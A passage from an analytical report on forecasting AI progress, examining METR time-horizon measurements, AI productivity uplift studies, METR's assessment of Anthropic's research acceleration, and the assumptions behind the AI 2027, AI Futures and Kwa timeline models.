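The conversion from ECI scores is harder to check. It fits a line relating ECI scores to the logarithm of the METR horizon, using models that have both, and then uses that line to estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score. The method has some support because both measures began rising faster in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. But the newest models are beyond the range where METR could measure horizons well, and because the line predicts the logarithm of the horizon, a small error in the line becomes a large error in hours.

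METR's measurements provide a rough test of these ratios. Its 80% horizons have been about four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, would have an 80% horizon of about 4 to 10 hours. Naam's 33-fold ratio implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, which is in that range. But an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios therefore look reasonable, while the 133-fold and 177-fold ratios are probably much too high.

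Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, so a forecaster who accepts that gap should push back any date for real work by 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by almost three years if they double every seven. At a 50% success rate the gap is about 18-fold (40 hours against 2 hours 13 minutes), which would add 15 months at the faster pace.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for a forecast than the gap's size. OpenAI's figures support the claim at 80% success but only weakly at 50%. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, but the 80% horizon had risen by only about three minutes.

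On METR's trend, horizons would have grown almost fourfold over those seven months, so the gap tripled at 80% success but grew by only about half at 50%. The two figures differ because agents' odds of success rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. Each month has only two bands, so even the larger change is uncertain.

Naam lists three objections to the argument, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. METR's own measurements suggest that this is a serious problem for the comparison with the best model on 1 September. It matters little for the 33-fold ratio, and not at all for the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon, which doesn't depend on the ECI.

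Another objection is that Anthropic might be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research supports this somewhat. But at the current pace of progress, Anthropic would have to be about 18 months ahead of OpenAI to close a 33-fold gap, which is hard to believe when Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic could have much stronger unreleased models, but outsiders can't check because it hasn't published usage data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this omission irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

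The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is the strongest. People have completed every task in METR's original suite, but real researchers ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for an experiment based on a false idea. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

The table shows how OpenAI's horizons change if some share of the tasks was impossible in both months and the agents' success rate on the rest follows METR's curve. The shares are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published a figure.

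| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1 hour to 3 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1 hour 12 minutes to 4 hours 8 minutes | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the October 80% horizon would be 2.7 times longer, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold. More importantly, most of the evidence that the gap is widening would disappear, because the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.9 months, almost as fast as on METR's suite.

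A fifth is probably too high for tasks that are impossible, but the same calculation applies to any failure unrelated to task length, such as a request so vague that a colleague would also have got it wrong. An employer who wants to know how often delegating works should count these failures, but a forecaster who wants to know when agents will match people should count only the ones where people would have succeeded. OpenAI's figures don't include a human success rate for comparison.

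### Whose hours?

The two horizons may also use different units. METR measures in contractor hours, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same code. OpenAI describes its bands only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates assume an OpenAI researcher who knows the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI could take one of METR's contractors ten hours.

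A fivefold difference in units would reduce the 33-fold gap to less than sevenfold, and an 18-fold difference would reduce it to less than twofold. The correction would probably be smaller for tasks that need little knowledge of the project, such as checking a training run. Unlike impossible tasks, a difference in units wouldn't change the growth rate, so it can't explain why the 80% horizon barely moved.

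Some of the gap is surely real, since agents do worse on messy work. The costlier tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used move the benchmark somewhat closer to OpenAI's results. Selection may even hide part of the gap, since researchers usually don't give agents work they expect them to fail. A forecaster should therefore expect agents' performance on real research tasks to lag behind their performance on METR's tasks by several doublings, but has little reason yet to expect the lag to keep growing.

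OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty with data it already has. It could rerun the March requests on the October models, using the files as they were in March, and have researchers grade both sets of results blind. That would hold the tasks fixed, including the impossible ones. To find out whose hours the classifier estimates, it could have its own researchers do a few hundred randomly chosen requests without agents. This would show how long the tasks take people and, from the failures, how many of the requests were reasonable.

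## Do capable agents speed up software work and AI research?

Even if OpenAI's agents finished every task researchers gave them, OpenAI's research might not go much faster, because someone would still have to review the results, wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The research route to transformative AI depends on how much sooner all the work gets done, which a success rate doesn't measure. At ordinary software companies, agents have produced much more code but little more finished software. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, but most of the evidence isn't public.

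### METR's experiments with programmers

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, and the cleanest way to measure it is a randomised experiment. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

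The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful evidence about self-reports. The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (an uplift of about 1.2) and by 4% for the new ones (about 1.04). The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either result could be chance.

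METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. More developers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

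Holding back a single task like that can hide the whole effect. Suppose the developer also has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer submits only those nine, the experiment shows no uplift.

The actual bias is probably much smaller, since METR believes that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That result supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but it doesn't cover tasks that nobody submitted. Hours saved can also overstate the value gained, because a developer who would never have spent 20 hours on a minor fix gains only the value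 of the fix, which may be small.

Agents also made working time harder to record, because some developers did something else while an agent was running and struggled to report how long each task had taken them. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Its current figures are best read as a rough lower bound for tools that are now about a year old.

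### More code, but not much more software

While the experiments measured how long single tasks took, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) looked at the output of whole companies. Chen and Stratton had records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI coding tools early with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

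After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, nor did the number of completed features and projects. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that each finished piece had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

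Review delayed the extra code. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Slower reviews can cancel most of the gain from faster coding. For example, if a hypothetical team spends 30% of its time writing code, 20% reviewing it and the rest on other things, halving the writing time with AI lets the team produce 18% more. If reviews then take 50% longer, the gain drops to 5%.

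*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates that three generations of AI tools, the latest being autonomous agents, together increased saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The increase in releases is large, but far smaller than the increase in code. For the generation before autonomous agents, Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 741% and releases by only 20%.

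Even release counts may overstate the benefit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a later paper that summarises this research, reports that software marketplaces gained more new applications without a matching rise in total use.

These studies are good evidence that a company's volume of code is not a reliable measure of its uplift from AI. They are weaker evidence about AI research. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before the strongest current agents were released, and include firms where many programmers may not have used the new tools. Companies may also learn to review code faster.

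Research has different bottlenecks. A researcher can often run a one-off experiment without the kind of review that a product needs, so review should delay extra code less often. But experiments need computing power, and a company has a limited amount. Agents can help by making the code more efficient. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That test covers one piece of code with a clear score, so it doesn't mean that a company's experiments now run 52 times faster.

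### What AI company staff report

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR's experiments found. Lifland and colleagues note that the average coding uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 with the company's internal models by November.

A 4x productivity uplift is a much stronger claim than survey respondents may realize. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The piece calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. An employee who answers "4" may be thinking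 only of the tasks that AI speeds up most.

METR's survey shows how much the wording matters. The median participant said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR (2026) expected this gap, because people use AI for some work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Participants also estimated that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown.

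Anthropic's surveys have other weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average. In another Anthropic survey, which wunan discussed on LessWrong, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean of more than 3.

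If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by the same factor as the developers in METR's first experiment, a reported uplift of 4 is really about 2.7, and a reported 12 is about 8. Nobody has checked whether the same factor applies. The rise in reported uplift is harder to dismiss than its level, because a constant bias would cancel out when comparing two surveys. The whole rise from 1.25 to 4 could be an illusion only if the factor by which staff overestimate had more than tripled in seven months.

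Anthropic also reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's time horizon paper, tried to estimate the research uplift from writing eight times as much code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the uplift has to be less than 8. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

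Inferring a speedup from the amount of code Anthropic produces assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and the GitHub study gives strong reason to doubt that. In that study, a 741% increase in code, or more than eight times as much, came with 20% more releases. Anthropic's increase in code was about the same size. Its engineers may use their extra code better than the average GitHub developer does, but the volume of code can't show whether they do.

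### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic instead measured whether the company's models were improving faster. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use.

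Their estimate of a doubling (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't cover METR's choices about how to analyse the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so that its scores understate how good its models are.

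The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that a one-off jump with Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. That explanation is harder to believe once the unreleased models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. That guess applies only to the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, which fits the low uplift that METR's developers had at that time.

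The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR also found that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind that finding. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

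### Doubling productivity doesn't double progress

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast.

The first step is that better research is only one source of progress. Forecasters often measure progress by effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

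Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to provide half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total growth to become twice as fast, progress in algorithms has to become three times as fast, because compute still provides 0.5 times the old total pace and algorithms have to provide the other 1.5. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth, their progress has to become 2.5 times as fast.

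The second step is that researchers' work is only one input to better algorithms, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two inputs matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. These are the results for different amounts of uplift, if algorithms used to provide half of all progress:

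| Uplift for researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Making researchers twice as productive therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten researchers working side by side would achieve less, because they have to coordinate and some work can't start until other work is finished.

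The required uplift also grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each later improvement takes more work. Cotra guesses that Anthropic would now need an uplift of about 10 to keep progress at twice the old pace, which is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report.

The close match may be a coincidence. If labour mattered somewhat more than compute for experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 in the formula instead of 0.5, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 5. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take an uplift of about 39. Even the staff's estimate would then be far too low to explain METR's finding. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

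### Is this the best signpost available?

Anyone who expects the research route has good reason to give METR's assessment more weight than another record time horizon. A time horizon is evidence only about the first step in the chain from a score to a transformation, while the assessment is about whether progress itself has sped up. If review, scarce computing power or poor research taste cancelled out the benefit of agents, Anthropic's models would not improve any faster, however much code its staff produced.

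METR also had far better access than outsiders usually get, and it formed its own judgments. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

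Much of the evidence still comes from tasks with clear answers, though, so AECI could speed up even if harder-to-measure abilities kept improving at their earlier pace. AI could have caused that acceleration too, since agents can write and grade large numbers of training tasks. Such an acceleration would be real but narrow progress, and weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do every part of research.

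Independence is also a problem. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR also needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work. Anthropic supplied the data and decided what could be published, while it was preparing to go public. Its incentives were mixed, because rapid progress may impress investors but a doubling caused by AI meets a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

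Without the redacted evidence, two quite different accounts fit what is public. In the first, the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. By Cotra's method, that requires an uplift of about 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff who report an uplift of 12 would be overstating it by a factor of two. In the second, progress is 1.4 times as fast, as it is when METR includes every developer's models, and AI caused half of the acceleration. AI alone would then have made progress less than 1.2 times as fast, which requires an uplift of just under 2. Participants in METR's survey reported a similar uplift in the value of their work, but the Anthropic staff would be overstating theirs by a factor of six.

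METR saw the hidden evidence and favours something close to the first account. That is a good reason to lean towards it, because METR had published experiments that found little or no uplift and had criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys. But doing so mostly means trusting a small team's judgement. Some public evidence supports the acceleration, but none supports the 80% figure. The research route depends on that figure because, if something else caused most of the acceleration, better agents wouldn't necessarily make it continue.

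Anthropic could settle much of this without revealing its methods. It could let a second outside group examine the same evidence, and publish the redacted parts once they are too old to help a competitor. It could also run METR's proposed experiment on its own staff by randomly choosing research teams to work without AI for a few weeks. In its experiments with open-source developers, METR struggled to distinguish an uplift of 1.04 from one of 1.2. Anthropic would only have to distinguish an uplift of 2 from one of 6, which should be possible even with a few dozen people.

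## How do timeline models turn a doubling time into a date?

The simplest timeline model needs only three numbers: the best agents' time horizon today, the horizon that a milestone requires, and the doubling time.

time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Suppose the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours and the milestone is one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. The table gives the wait in months for this and other milestones. It uses METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the two ends of its interval (2.1 and 4.9 months), and the old trend of seven months.

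| Required horizon | Doublings | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| One work-year | 5.6 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Three work-years | 7.2 | 15 | 26 | 35 | 51 |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | 19 | 32 | 44 | 63 |

Counting from November 2026, agents would reach a one-year horizon in November 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2030 at the slowest.

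Tripling the required horizon, whatever its length, adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. An error in the doubling time changes the date more because it multiplies the whole wait. Raising the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the one-year milestone by 19 months and the ten-year one by 31.

The date also depends on the starting horizon. For a milestone that requires 80% reliability, starting from an 80% horizon of about 8 hours instead of 40 adds another eight months at the recent pace.

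### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The formula assumes that the doubling time never changes. Under superexponential growth it keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes d months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take:

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × d. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 36 months. This is the wait in months, again starting from 40 hours:

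| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 | 7 |
| One work-year | 20 | 16 |
| Ten work-years | 32 | 22 |
| 1,200 work-years | 57 | 29 |
| Unlimited | Never | 36 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date of a nearby milestone, but it matters more than anything else for a distant one. The size of the reduction in doubling time also matters more for distant milestones. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the one-year milestone moves by only two months, but the date when the horizon becomes unlimited moves from three years away to six.

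One reason to expect this kind of growth, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) suggest in *Timelines Forecast*, is that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require learning to plan. The AI Futures Project adds that some future AI will presumably beat people at tasks of every length. If a horizon means the length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person, that AI has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

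But METR defines a horizon by how often an agent succeeds, whether or not a person would do better. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could outperform everyone at every task and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge this, and say it is unclear how much the argument shows about the range of horizons they are forecasting.

### The model behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* is a technical supplement to AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than an Automated Coder. To have a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

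The first of the supplement's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The two forecasters disagreed greatly about the required horizon. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were slower than the best engineers. Jurkovic chose six weeks. Their central estimates give these dates before any other adjustment:

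| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 10 work-years | 1.5 work-months |
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 10 |
| Date if growth is exponential | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |

The required horizons differ by a factor of 80, which puts the two dates more than two years apart with exponential growth but only eight months apart with superexponential growth. Lifland gave each kind of growth a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down.

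The model then adds about four months for making the agents cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the public does. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research as the milestone approaches. In Lifland's central estimate, a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast.

The program draws each of these inputs at random from a range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median date was in 2027 for both forecasters. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

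Lifland preferred the second method, which starts from the date when agents match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, and adds the months of progress needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and a real job. Lifland allowed 18 months for reaching longer horizons, six for working without clear feedback, three for handling large codebases, about seven for cost and speed, five and a half for anything forgotten, and smaller amounts for the rest. These central estimates add up to about 42 months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave estimates that add up to about 75 months, including 18 for working without clear feedback. They expected a superhuman coder in 2032, while Lifland's version gave December 2028.

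The starting horizon was a measurement, and the doubling time was a compromise between several measured trends. Nearly everything else was judgement, including the 10% reduction and the size of every gap.

### An objection to the curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the supplement and its code. titotal, a computational physicist, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. The date at which it reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage reduction. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction, that date is 45 months after the start. An agent could begin with a horizon of one nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still get it there before the end of 2029.

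A Reddit user ran a similar test on the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The nanosecond example exposes a real weakness, although nobody proposes to start there. Forecasters spent a lot of effort estimating the required horizon, but under this curve their answer barely affected the date. The date depended mostly on the 10% figure, and the original model gave no uncertainty range for it and no evidence for that particular value.

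METR's data couldn't supply the evidence. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 models that METR had measured by then. Both fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the horizon was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other.

titotal also doubted the argument about skills. A one-week job may be within reach of an amateur who follows tutorials, whereas a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. AI models also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from, so longer tasks could get harder for them instead of easier.

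Another problem was in the part of the model that represents AI speeding up research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Because the model applied this speed-up to every simulation, even its "exponential" case was superexponential.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in the comments. They acknowledged several errors, including that a graph they had shared publicly did not represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecast should include every factor that matters, even those without data, and said they knew of no better model. Lifland added that someone who accepted the rest of the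 model but ruled out superexponential growth, except from AI's effect on research, should still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

Lifland had already released a revised version, which replaced the fixed 10% with a range and let the superexponential growth begin later in some simulations. It also corrected how the model handled diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more research than the last. That correction alone moved the first method's median 13 months later.

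Later results allow a rough test of the curves. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 18 months after the model's starting point. Its 80% horizon was probably between 4 and 10 hours, judging from its 50% horizon. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts 4 hours, the superexponential curve about 7, and METR's old seven-month trend only 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right to use a faster doubling time, but the evidence can't yet show whether they were right about the superexponential curve.

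By September 2027, the constant doubling time gives an 80% horizon of about 25 hours, and the superexponential curve gives more than 340. That gap should be large enough for METR to tell the two apart despite its wide uncertainty ranges, if it has enough long tasks by then to measure either horizon.

### From calendar time to effective compute

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, plots horizons against effective compute instead of the calendar. It therefore doesn't need the calendar trend's assumption that companies will keep adding computing power and researchers at the same rate. The model calculates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon has taken, extends that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and simulates how quickly a leading company could reach it.

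Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons double every four months, so each doubling takes 2.15 times as much effective compute. The 5.6 doublings from 40 hours to a work-year then take about 76 times as much. At the present rate of growth, a company reaches a work-year horizon in 23 months. The wait would fall to 17 months if automated research raised growth to twentyfold a year, and rise to 32 months if a chip shortage cut it to fivefold.

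The real model works out this growth rate at each step through a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
2. Human and AI coders together, with a supply of computing power, determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. What it learns makes the algorithms more efficient, though each further gain takes more research than the last.
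5. More efficient algorithms mean more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is weaker in the newer model than in the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's central estimates and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the newer model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. It attributes roughly a year each to limited compute for experiments, slower growth in companies' compute and staff, and new estimates for other inputs, mainly those that describe the horizon trend. Most of the five-year difference therefore came from changes to the model, and much less came from agents' results in the eight months between the two versions.

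The forecast date still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's inputs gave an Automated Coder in 2029. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the date to 2034, and also using a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. But Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, because anyone who expects exponential growth probably also has a different view of the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

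That required horizon is another judgement. Kokotajlo put it at three years until April 2026, when he cut it to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). No measurement shows which figure is right. Under the plain formula, the cut removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using by then.

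### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model depended too much on time horizons. Changing one of its 33 inputs, which controls how superexponential the growth is, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a replacement that has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

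The model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that AI does those tasks so quickly that they never hold anyone up, and that people spend all their time on the rest. Human labour therefore counts for 1 / (1 − f) times as much as before, or 100 times as much if AI does 99% of the tasks. Algorithms then improve at this rate:

rate of improvement of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

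S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share of automated tasks depends on effective compute, C × S:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation spreads after that.

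A shortcut shows roughly where the result comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute was therefore growing 13-fold a year. Going from 37.5% of tasks to 99% raises f / (1 − f) by a factor of 165. If effective compute simply kept growing at 13-fold a year, this would be the date of 99% automation for the middle and the two ends of Kwa's range for 1/v:

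| 1/v | Growth needed in effective compute | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | Spring 2034 |

The full model gives a median in 2032. It adds a speed-up from automated research, but in it improvements also become harder to find and compute grows more slowly after 2029. These effects seem to largely cancel out. In Kwa's tests, v and β affected the date much more than the other inputs did.

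Kwa's model makes several cautious assumptions, including that AI never takes over the last fraction of the work and that its research taste never improves separately from its other abilities. Kwa still thinks any reasonable model will have superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. The result is fairly robust within Kwa's model, because a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

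Its inputs are less well supported. METR calls them "basically educated guesses", taken partly from other timeline models, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the whole project. Researchers probably can't test the model against the past, because AI did almost none of the research before 2025. Leaving out time horizons removes one poorly understood number, but v is also hard to measure. To estimate it, researchers would have to track how much of a real research job AI can do as models improve, and the surveys and experiments at AI companies have only begun to provide that data.

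The result does not independently confirm the AI Futures Model either. Kwa started from that model and simplified it, so the two share the idea of a feedback loop and much of its mathematics, and could easily be wrong in the same way.

### Why add uplift and revenue?

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on time horizons, because the horizon an Automated Coder needs was still a guess and people strongly disagreed about whether growth was superexponential. So the group added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

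The group explains the first with a simple model that has three inputs. The model extrapolates the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. For example, an uplift of 1.5 is a gain of 0.5, and doubling that gain to 1 raises the uplift to 2.

time to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues published the update in mid-August 2026, so the date is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

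| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
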